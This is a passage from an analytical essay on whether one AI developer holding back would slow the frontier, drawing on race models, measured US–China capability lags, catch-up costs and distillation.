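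Few of them could afford to do this on ByteDance's scale. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance's other businesses can pay for a period of weaker models.

In Gan's model, learning runs only from the leader to the follower. MTS Live points out that Chinese developers pioneered several techniques that are now central to American models. If the leader also learns from its followers, a halt by the leader slows the world's progress less than the model implies.

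Gan's study is a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. Gan discloses using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and reports checking all the output. The catch-up formula is correct and can be verified by hand in a few lines. The simulations with accelerating research are harder for an outsider to check.

### Several developers near the front

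The argument that the leader pulls the others along is mostly about China and the United States, but Anthropic is only one American developer, and its closest competitors are also American. Tom's Hardware places OpenAI, Google and Meta between Anthropic and the best Chinese model, and in November OpenAI trailed Anthropic by fewer points than OpenAI had just gained with one release. If Anthropic alone stopped, the next developer would be a company with its own large stock of chips, probably only slightly behind. That is much closer to the example in which a halt delays the frontier by one month.

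Gan (2026), in the companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing developers, each doing its own research on its own compute. When only one follows a rule to go much slower, risk falls, but by less than it would if the rule bound all three. This follows partly from the assumption that the developers learn nothing from each other, so the other two lose nothing when one halts.

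In reality the American developers learn from each other, through published methods, shared suppliers and staff who change jobs. Even so, one company's halt would have a limited effect. The companion paper also describes an ideal form of open source, in which every developer publishes its findings at once and all of them work from one shared frontier. If one of three equal developers stops, total research input falls by a third and, with Gan's exponent of one half, the frontier's pace falls by about 18 per cent. Each developer depends completely on the shared pool of knowledge, but the other two keep adding to it. Chinese followers would also still have the other two companies' models to distil.

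The usual reply is that the leader in this argument is American companies as a group. The AI Futures Project, ChinaTalk and Parrack all write about a slowdown across these companies, which a government could impose. The nearest follower outside the group is several months behind, short of chips and at least partly dependent on American work. It is plausible that the group pulls its followers along, even if Gan's 81 per cent is much too high. A single company has only a weak pull on the others unless it is far ahead of them.

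The most permissive developer's position therefore matters. If it is among the leaders, it can keep going at nearly full pace when the others stop, and the maximum rule describes the outcome well. If it is a follower that gets most of its progress from the leaders, its willingness to go further has little effect at first. In the example with the six-month lead, it would need a year to reach the level where the others stopped, and would then advance the frontier at a fifth of the old pace.

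## The case that competition moves everyone together

In both the maximum rule and the follower model, each developer chooses its speed independently, and the two differ on the combined effect of those choices. In the third position, developers choose their speed in response to their rivals, so a careful company in a close race may go almost as fast as a bold one. How fast they all go then depends mostly on how much there is to gain from being first.

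An early model of this kind, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), deals with precautions rather than speed. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster, so e measures how much a team minds losing.

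Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The two effects balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

as long as this is below 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and disaster follows half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If losing is only half as bad, two teams take full precautions. The teams all have the same preferences and none is reckless by nature.

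### What a month of delay costs

Gan models a race among three developers, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed share of its compute to capability research and 5 per cent to safety research. If all three choose one half for capability research, they finish in 18 months in the model, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe (a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI) along the way.

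Each of three developers has a business worth B and competes for a prize worth 3B, which stands for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a developer's odds but doesn't guarantee the prize, because customers can switch later. A developer that arrives a year before its two rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together. A catastrophe caused by any one of them wipes out what all three have.

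If one of three equal developers finishes a month later, it gets its money later, which costs it 0.25 per cent of its expected total. Its chance of winning the prize also drops from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent. Its expected total was 2B (B from its own business and a third of the 3B prize), so the lower chance costs it about another 2.5 per cent. The month's delay therefore costs it about 2.75 per cent.

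In return the world becomes somewhat safer, because safety research gets more time before each dangerous step. But the delay makes only the developer's own system safer, and that system accounts for a third of the danger. Let V be the fall in the total danger if all three took a month longer, where "danger" means the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole race. One developer's delay achieves only a third of V, so it accepts the month only if

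V ≥ 3 × 2.75% ≈ 8.3%

This is the hurdle for a racing developer. A common rule that delays all three developers equally leaves each one's odds of winning the prize unchanged. The industry then compares the whole of V with the 0.25 per cent lost by waiting, so its hurdle is 0.25 per cent, one thirty-third of the racing developer's.

| Situation | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for capability research | Length of the race (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
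|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The developers and the technology are the same in all three rows. The prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the 8.3 per cent. If a head start counted for half as much, racing developers would put 8 per cent of their compute into capability research and take 29 months. If it counted for twice as much, they would reach the 95 per cent limit and finish in under 15 months.

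Extra safety work can even speed up frontier progress. When Gan makes every developer spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, the racing developers raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, because speed has become less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to 54 per cent, but the race ends after about 16 months instead of 18. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American companies signed in September 2026. It provides for internal controls and outside audits but no limit on speed, so in the model it can lower the risk but does not slow the race.

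### When one developer holds back

Gan then fixes one developer's research share at a low level and lets the other two respond. If that developer cuts its share from 50 to 0.06 per cent, the level a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, and this drop is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves.

These are results about risk. To see what happens to the frontier level, one can put the rivals' research share into Gan's formula for the length of the race. If x is the share in per cent, the length in months is

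T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x))

The fastest developer reaches the finish first, so its share is the one that counts.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' share | First arrival (months) | Chance of catastrophe | First arrival if all follow the rule (months) | Chance of catastrophe if all follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 18.0 | 75% | 18 | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 | 68% | 28 | 52% |
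| 5% | 44% | 18.7 | 65% | 33 | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 | 57% | 69 | 6% |

Near-total restraint by one of three developers delays the frontier by two months, while the common rule delays it by 51. Under the maximum rule, restraint by one developer would cause no delay, so on this measure the two positions imply nearly the same result in that case.

The risk falls by more than the frontier moves because Gan gives each developer's system a third of the total danger and adds the three together. The restrained developer removes most of its own third, which would cut the chance of catastrophe to 61 per cent even if its rivals did not react. Their slowing accounts for only the last four points of the drop. If risk depended on the strongest system alone, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the chance would be about 71 per cent. The benefit of one developer's restraint therefore depends heavily on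 whether three companies at the frontier are three separate sources of danger or one.

The same question affects the delay. When only two developers race from the start, Gan finds that each puts 11 per cent into capability research and the race lasts almost 28 months. That is eight months longer than in the table's last row, where two companies race and the third has practically left. The two-developer race is slower because Gan assigns half of the danger to each developer, which gives each more reason to slow down, whereas the rivals of a restrained third developer are still assigned only a third each. If a company's system is equally dangerous however many others exist, the smaller delay in the table's last row is the better estimate.

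### When rivals speed up

Rivals do not have to slow down when one developer does. As its competitor falls away, each remaining developer has a better chance of the prize, and this has two opposite effects. A contest nearer to an even match is more sensitive to a small head start, which makes speed more valuable. But the developer also has more to lose. For small cuts by one of N equal developers, Gan derives a simple condition:

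rivals slow down if prize / business value > N × (N − 2)

When one developer holds back, its rivals speed up if the ratio of the prize to a developer's business is below a threshold. With three developers the threshold is 3, the ratio Gan assumes, so a very small cut has no effect on rivals and a larger one makes them slow down. With four developers, the prize would have to be worth more than eight times a developer's business for rivals to slow down, and with five, roughly the number of American companies that can compete at the frontier, more than fifteen times. So unless the prize is enormous, one company's restraint would tempt the others to go a little faster. With Gan's numbers they could not, because four or five developers already race at the 95 per cent limit.

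The developers in Gan's model are identical, so none of them is permissive. If one of the three ignored the danger completely, it would put 95 per cent of its compute into capability research and, by the formula, finish after 14.6 months. Its rivals would lose almost exactly as much from a month's delay as before, so they would stay close to 50 per cent. That one developer would therefore move the frontier 3.4 months earlier, as the maximum rule predicts. Competition explains why ordinary developers go as fast as they do, but in this model a permissive one can still move the frontier further.

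### More developers, more speed

In race models, unlike the unilateralist's curse, a larger group is usually more dangerous even if nobody misjudges anything. Gan finds a hurdle of 5.0 per cent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four, while capability research rises from 11 to 50 to 95 per cent of compute. Each additional developer is another rival to take the prize from, and leaves every developer responsible for a smaller share of the danger.

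Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities across the board. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but in larger markets they race even though they expect to lose by it. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes the outcome safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size. They conclude that mergers, limits on resources and ways for firms to bind themselves can help in some circumstances.

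Adding developers does not always increase risk-taking or capability research. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks that strong teams don't need to take. If skill also matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams makes the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be weak. In one version of Gan's model, each developer's system is equally dangerous regardless of how many developers there are, and capability research can fall as developers join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because there are more dangerous systems.

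### What the figures rest on

Gan calls the numbers a scenario, not estimates. The 75 per cent and the 18 months are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that racing developers put 50 per cent of their compute into capability research, and then sets how much a head start counts so that the model gives that figure. The model therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be to make such a race rational, but it is not evidence that the prize drives real developers.

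Lower risks weaken the conclusion. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month, which is about seven times the hurdle under a common rule instead of 33 times. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, developers go past 50 per cent even without a prize, because they discount the future and neglect the danger they impose on others. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys do not assume a full-speed race, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a developer who holds such a view would hurry even without a rival.

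The model makes two simplifications that matter for restraint. First, each developer chooses one research share for the whole race, so none can hold back for three months, see what the others do and then decide. Second, developers ignore revenue from customers when they choose. In reality, a company that moves chips from research to customers earns money from them, which makes slowing down less expensive than in the model. But a company with a worse AI model loses customers, which makes slowing down more expensive. Gan does not say which effect is larger.

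### Restraint that depends on an answer

Fudenberg and Koh relax both restrictions in their model of two firms and a rising safety threshold. Each firm can change its speed at any time. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. The outcome depends on how large the danger is, which the authors express as a constant rate that would make an endless race equally unattractive:

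| Danger | What the two firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; lasting joint restraint is impossible |
| Between the two limits | Racing or joint restraint |
| Above (1 − g)α | Joint restraint; permanent racing no longer holds |

The first limit arises because the danger depends only on the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A firm that races while its rival keeps to the safe pace faces the same danger as if both raced, and it earns at least as much. So if the firms do better when both race than when both hold back, either one will break away from joint restraint.

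In the middle case, where the danger lies between the two limits, the same developer may or may not hold the frontier back, depending on what it expects of its rival. In one example α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1.0, and the danger is 0.9. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold, with its rival slightly behind. If the leader slows to the pace of safety progress, the rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, the frontier stays safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety, and its payoff is 0.340, against 0.345 for racing from the start. That loss is only 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to keep a leader from slowing down if it expects its rival to keep racing.

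The heads of leading developers describe their position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but considered an enforceable agreement very hard to reach. The speakers risk nothing by making such statements while no agreement exists, but the statements fit the middle case better than the first.

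Firms can respond to a rival's progress only if they can see it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide a new model until release. A firm that races in secret builds up a lead of (1 − g) times the delay before its rival can react. With g at one half, a delay of six weeks, about as long as Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview in-house, would give it a lead equal to three weeks of full-speed progress. In the middle range of danger, joint restraint survives only if the delay is short enough, so Fudenberg and Koh see a use for outside evaluators who report on unreleased models. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams that know each other's capabilities take more risks than teams that know nothing. Their teams choose once and cannot respond, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners.

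*Racing to Ruin* presents a separate model in which the danger comes only from building stronger systems, and a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the frontier ends up between the point where a firm with no serious rival would stop and the higher point where a firm would stop even if it believed its rival had already stopped. In one of the paper's examples, both points are at 1.0 when the firms split the market evenly whatever they do. If market share instead depends on who is ahead, with a sensitivity of 1 in the paper's units, the range becomes 1.9 to 3.5, even though the firms' attitude to danger is the same.

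In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rational firms can race until disaster is certain if each learns slowly enough that the other has stopped, because neither gains by stopping first. The model then lets each firm suspect that the other is a type that never stops. If that suspicion is strong enough, every possible outcome is a race to disaster, even when both firms are rational and would gladly stop together. The belief that a rival is permissive can therefore raise the frontier even if no permissive developer exists.

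## How soon others reach the same level, and what it costs them

The models in the last three sections require a figure for how far apart the developers are, and in most of them that figure is an assumption. Several organisations have measured the gap and found that American companies are weeks or a few months apart, while the best Chinese and open-weight models trail them by roughly half a year. The cost of catching up is harder to measure, because any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper while the newest level keeps getting more expensive.

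### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then to June 2026, 17 models held the lead, including Claude 3 Opus. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

The seven-week figure understates how durable a developer's lead is. Epoch counts models rather than developers, so a stay at the top ends even when a company replaces its own best model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it, and the company stayed in front for more than six months in a row. By Epoch's scores and release dates, OpenAI led again from 16 April to 18 November 2025 with four successive models, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch also counts any increase in the score, however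 small, as a change of leader. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex by 0.7 points, although the uncertainty range for each model is more than 10 points wide.

The table makes a more useful comparison by showing when each developer reached one level, Gemini 3 Pro's score. The figures are Epoch's, except the score for Kimi K3, which scaling01 calculated from the first test results.

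| Developer | First model at or above Gemini 3 Pro's score | Score | Release date | Days after Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 18 November 2025 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 153.7 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.3 | 5 February 2026 | 79 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 8 April 2026 | 141 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 155.5 | 16 July 2026 | 240 |

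Training a large model takes months, so OpenAI must have nearly finished GPT-5.2 when Google released Gemini 3 Pro and cannot have built it in response. If Google had stopped for good that November, the frontier would still have passed Gemini 3 Pro's level before Christmas. For companies this close together, the raw lead is a fair guide to the catch-up time, and restraint by one of them holds back the frontier for a few weeks. Moonshot's eight-month lag, by contrast, was long enough for it to have studied Gemini 3 Pro and several better models before it finished its own.

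### Half a year behind

Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model lagged the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the old frontier model rather than come within the margin of error. The score gap averaged 8 points, about the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months. Epoch's earlier figure for the lag, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

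An average hides large jumps. On 19 April 2026 the best open-weight model was Zhipu's GLM-5.1, which scored just below GPT-5, a model more than eight months old. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored above GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5 Pro, and the lag on the strict reading fell to five months. A claim that China has "caught up" or "fallen behind" can therefore depend on whether the speaker measured just before or after a release.

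Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. In this comparison, a Chinese model counts as level with an American one if it comes within one point. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this lag and the open-weight lag largely describe the same companies, and part of the difference between them comes from the method and the period. The newest models in the Chinese comparison date from December 2025, so it is also about a year old.

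Later estimates are similar. For Kimi K3 in July, scaling01 found a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. 80,000 Hours puts China six and a half months behind across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven months. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, its own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Two of the council's fellows put the American lead at about seven months.

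In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures the lag in cyberattack ability. On 70 short hacking tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this second result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. For models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap narrowed. AISI warns that the narrowing does not predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two American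 models made in April.

By November, Tom's Hardware was reporting that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. In September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had estimated a gap of three to six months for open-weight models. The article says the gap could grow because Chinese companies are losing access to rented American chips in other Asian countries and American companies have made distillation harder. It gives no source for the nine-month figure, which assumes that these measures work. The best recent measurement it cites is Epoch's, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, so the current gap may be larger, but nobody has shown that it is nine months.

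### What distorts the measured lags

All these comparisons use release dates, so they leave out models that developers have finished but not released. If American companies hold finished models back longer than Chinese ones do, the real gap is wider than the measured one. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in America could add about a month to the gap. Epoch says its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too short because the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Chinese companies can have unreleased models too, so the error is only the difference between the two delays.

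Developers can also train for the tests, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its index can overestimate models optimised for particular benchmarks. According to Epoch, open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, which developers cannot see in advance, perhaps because open-weight developers work harder on the public ones.

Kimi K3's lag depends heavily on which test is used. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, but according to scaling01, those included no tests of cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, and little serious mathematics. On Artificial Analysis's index, it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The Decoder reported that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and its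 American counterpart later tested it on turning flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Its lag therefore ranges from about six weeks to more than seven months, and the short figures come from the tests that are easiest to prepare for.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is even harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, found Chinese models trailing by 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent. In late November the best Chinese model was 28 per cent below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. The tests differ, so these figures do not form a trend. Even on one test, a percentage is a poor guide to how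 long the follower will take to catch up. If the leader scores 97 out of 100 and the follower 94, the last three points may cover the hardest problems, which take the longest to solve.

The most serious limitation for the question of restraint is that all these figures are raw leads, not catch-up times. scaling01 comes closer by extending the trends of Moonshot and Zhipu, and forecasts that they will match Claude Mythos Preview 8.6 and 8.8 months after its launch, with a range of about 6.6 to 12.5 months for Zhipu. This forward-looking gap is well above the backward-looking gap of about five months. It is still not a catch-up time in the sense used here, because the trends come from a period in which the American companies kept advancing and gave the others something new to learn from.

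### Why an old level gets cheaper

Once one developer reaches a capability level, the next can reach it with less compute and money. Training methods improve, so the same compute produces a better model, and better chips provide more compute for the same money. The next developer also avoids many of the leader's failed experiments. This can save a lot of compute, because AI companies spend more compute on experiments than on the final training of the models they release.

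Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples of how fast known results spread. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed with their own within months, some of them using several times less compute.

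Estimates of how fast the cost falls differ widely. Epoch has estimated that the compute needed for a given level falls about threefold a year in one analysis and sixfold in another. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, estimated a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall for developers who are catching up. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found in 2025 that the price of running a model with a given test score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year.

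These figures measure different things. If better methods alone cut the compute needed threefold each year, a follower that also copies the leader's choices and trains on its outputs can save more. Falling prices also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, and they apply to using a model rather than building one. Much also depends on which models are compared, as Epoch's data on individual models show. In this table, each later model used much less training compute than the earlier one and scored at least as high.

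| Earlier model | Score | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Later model | Score | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Months between | Times less compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 21 | DeepSeek-V3 | 133 | 3.3 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 142 | 33 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 142 | 4.0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 147 | 500 | Kimi K2.5 | 148 | 5.8 | 7 | 86 |

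The first pair implies that the compute needed fell a little under threefold a year, though DeepSeek-V3 was also clearly the better model, so the true rate was higher. The third pair gives an 86-fold fall in seven months. But Epoch calls the compute figure for Grok 4 speculative and thinks the model was probably inefficient for its size. Other American models reached similar scores at about the same time, almost certainly with less compute. Comparing an inefficient first model with an efficient follower gives a much higher rate than comparing two efficient models. A figure like 60 times a year is therefore plausible for some followers, but it combines progress in methods with the first model's inefficiency.

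The compute in the table also covers only the training of the final model. DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 for claiming to have trained a model for about $6 million. According to the AI Futures Project, later analysis suggested the real cost was nearer $1.6 billion, because the company had bought a large stock of chips before American controls tightened. The $6 million is roughly what it would cost to repeat the final training run with everything else in place.

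Customers also pay less for an old level of capability. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 for each task that both it and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved reliably, while DeepSeek's model, released five months later, cost $0.28. The saving was much smaller with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model, which cost $6.12 a task against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, which may not match the actual cost of the computing.

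Frontier developers, like their followers, can sell older levels of capability cheaply. In a Bloomberg Businessweek test, published in Spanish as El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), seven models built an online coffee shop from the same instructions. Most of the sites worked perfectly. The work cost $48.99 with Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3, $4.35 with OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. The company that advanced the frontier benefits from better methods as much as anyone does, and can offer last year's capability at a price close to its rivals'.

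### Why the newest level gets dearer

The leading developer has nobody to copy, so it has to pay for its own experiments, and each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the previous one took, as ChinaTalk points out. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 17 times as much compute to train Grok 3 in early 2025 as OpenAI had used for GPT-4 almost two years earlier, an increase of about four times a year. But that is one company, and Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is only about three times GPT-4's compute. Total spending is also higher than the cost of the final training run, because reasoning models need a lot of experimentation. Epoch expects the leading companies to soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and hold millions of chips.

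The cost of training the best model rises each year, while the cost of matching an earlier one falls. As an example with invented amounts, suppose that the best model of 2025 costs $100 million in training compute. The leaders' spending on their best model quadruples each year, and the cost of reaching a level that somebody has already reached falls sixfold each year, the higher of Epoch's two estimates.

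| Cost of reaching | In 2025 ($ million) | In 2026 ($ million) | In 2027 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best level of 2025 | 100 | 17 | 3 |
| The best level of 2026 | – | 400 | 67 |
| The best level of 2027 | – | – | 1,600 |

Costs fall along each row and rise along the diagonal. A follower that can spend $17 million in 2026 and $67 million in 2027 reaches the leaders' previous-year level each time. Its budget and its models' capabilities grow as fast as the leaders', and it stays exactly one year behind. Journalists could accurately report that it matched a $400 million model for a sixth of the money. But the frontier level would be the same without this follower, because the leaders have already passed the level it matches.

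If the leaders stop after 2026, the follower catches up in 2027 for $67 million but then has no one left to copy. Anyone who wants the frontier to rise further must pay for a level that nobody has demonstrated. If general progress in methods still makes that step three times cheaper each year and the follower's budget keeps quadrupling, the follower can afford it about 15 months later. The frontier therefore rises well over a year later than it would have, and only if the follower is willing to go beyond what the leaders built. If general progress made the step six times cheaper each year, the delay would be 12 months.

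### From compute to months

The same reasoning gives a rough formula for the lag that a shortage of compute should produce. Let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, g the factor by which the leader's compute grows in a year, and c the factor by which a known level gets cheaper in a year. The level that the leader reached L years ago cost it g^L times less than it spends now, and has become another c^L times cheaper since. The follower can afford it when

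R = (g × c)^L, so L = ln R / ln(g × c)

These lags assume g is 4 and use two values of R. The first is 10, the gap Epoch uses for companies short of compute. The second is 3.5, Parrack's estimate for a leading American company compared with a Chinese counterpart.

| How much cheaper a known level gets each year | Lag if the follower has a tenth of the compute (months) | Lag if the leader has 3.5 times as much (months) |
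|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11.1 | 6.0 |
| 6 times | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| 16 times | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 60 times | 5.0 | 2.7 |

The measured lag of four to seven months fits the table if Chinese companies have about a tenth of the leaders' compute and the compute needed to reach a known level falls very fast, or if they have rather more compute and the amount needed falls more slowly. The formula fits both cases, and nobody knows the true ratio well. Estimates of the ratio between whole countries include five (an older AI Futures Project forecast), nine (Parrack) and 16 (80,000 Hours). In each case the lag is steady, so a follower can have a tenth of the leader's compute for years without catching up or falling far behind.

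The formula also gives a catch-up time. Suppose the tenfold case is right and the cost of reaching a known capability level falls 16-fold a year, so the lag is 6.6 months. Part of that decline comes from the leaders' work. If they stopped and the decline slowed to 3-fold a year, the follower would need 11.1 months to reach their last level, two-thirds longer than its measured lag. That is close to the year that the AI Futures Project assumes, but the estimate depends entirely on how much of the cost decline the leaders cause.

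### Why imitation alone does not close the gap

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu together. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch asked whether companies so far behind in spending could make up the difference by being more efficient. They can invent better methods than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Copying helps a follower catch up only if it gains more from the method than the leader does, since a method that makes both twice as efficient leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

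Epoch doubts that poorer companies can catch up by inventing faster. Their researchers are talented, and a shortage of compute pushes them to try risky ideas that save it. But testing an idea at full scale takes a lot of compute, and some methods help more the larger the model is. Richer companies also pay more. Epoch estimates that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after allowing for lower prices in China. Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and reasoning models.

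Copying a rival's methods works, but it is slow. A company that learned everything about a rival's model on its release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own, by Epoch's estimate, and the leader would advance in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would hardly do if they could simply copy. Leading companies also learn from other developers, by reading the papers that open-weight developers publish and by hiring people from poorer labs.

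Epoch considers training on the leaders' output the most promising of the three approaches. This training may cut the compute needed several-fold, but Epoch doubts that it can make up for a tenfold gap, and a leader can keep its best model private. Epoch concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot compete at the frontier, although it calls its evidence limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that would change that conclusion.

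One objection is that the leaders have not pulled away. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter essay on Zhipu's model, the writer finds it odd that American companies can't get clear of their Chinese rivals despite their commanding lead in resources. Epoch's explanation, which fits the formula above, is that the gap in capability has not changed much because the gap in compute has not. A constant advantage in compute gives a constant lead in months. To pull away, the leaders would need their advantage to grow, and Epoch thinks it may in the next two or three years, as America builds data centres and export controls slow construction in China.

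Matching the leader's test scores also doesn't give a developer the leader's position. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that when DeepSeek released V4, it admitted it had too few chips to offer the stronger version to most customers. A company in that position earns less from each new model and so has less money for the next one. Even if it is very permissive, it can still reach each new level about half a year after the leaders.

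That can change, because these developers lack chips rather than skill. Epoch lists smuggling chips, renting them abroad, better Chinese chips and a national effort to build more data centres as ways they could become rich in compute. A developer that succeeded would lag less and could also reach capability levels that nobody had reached before.

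## How much followers learn from the leader's models

The best Chinese developers reach each new level about half a year after the American leaders, using a fraction of the compute. One explanation is that they train on the answers of American models. How much this helps them is disputed, as is whether a model could surpass the one it learned from.

### From a strong model's answers to training data

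In distillation, a weaker model, called the student, trains on the output of a stronger one, called the teacher. For example, a developer that wants its model to get better at repairing faulty software might send the teacher many faulty programs and store the replies, including the reasoning behind them if the provider shows it. The developer then runs each repaired program and discards the replies whose programs still fail. The student trains on the remaining replies much as it did on ordinary text in pretraining, and gets better at repairing programs it has never seen.

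The student saves compute because it doesn't have to search for successful answers. A model that learns the same skill by trial and error (reinforcement learning) produces many failed attempts for every success, and its developer spends compute on all of them. The teacher's replies are mostly successes, and another company has already spent the compute to find them. Replies that include the reasoning are more useful because the student also sees the steps between question and answer.

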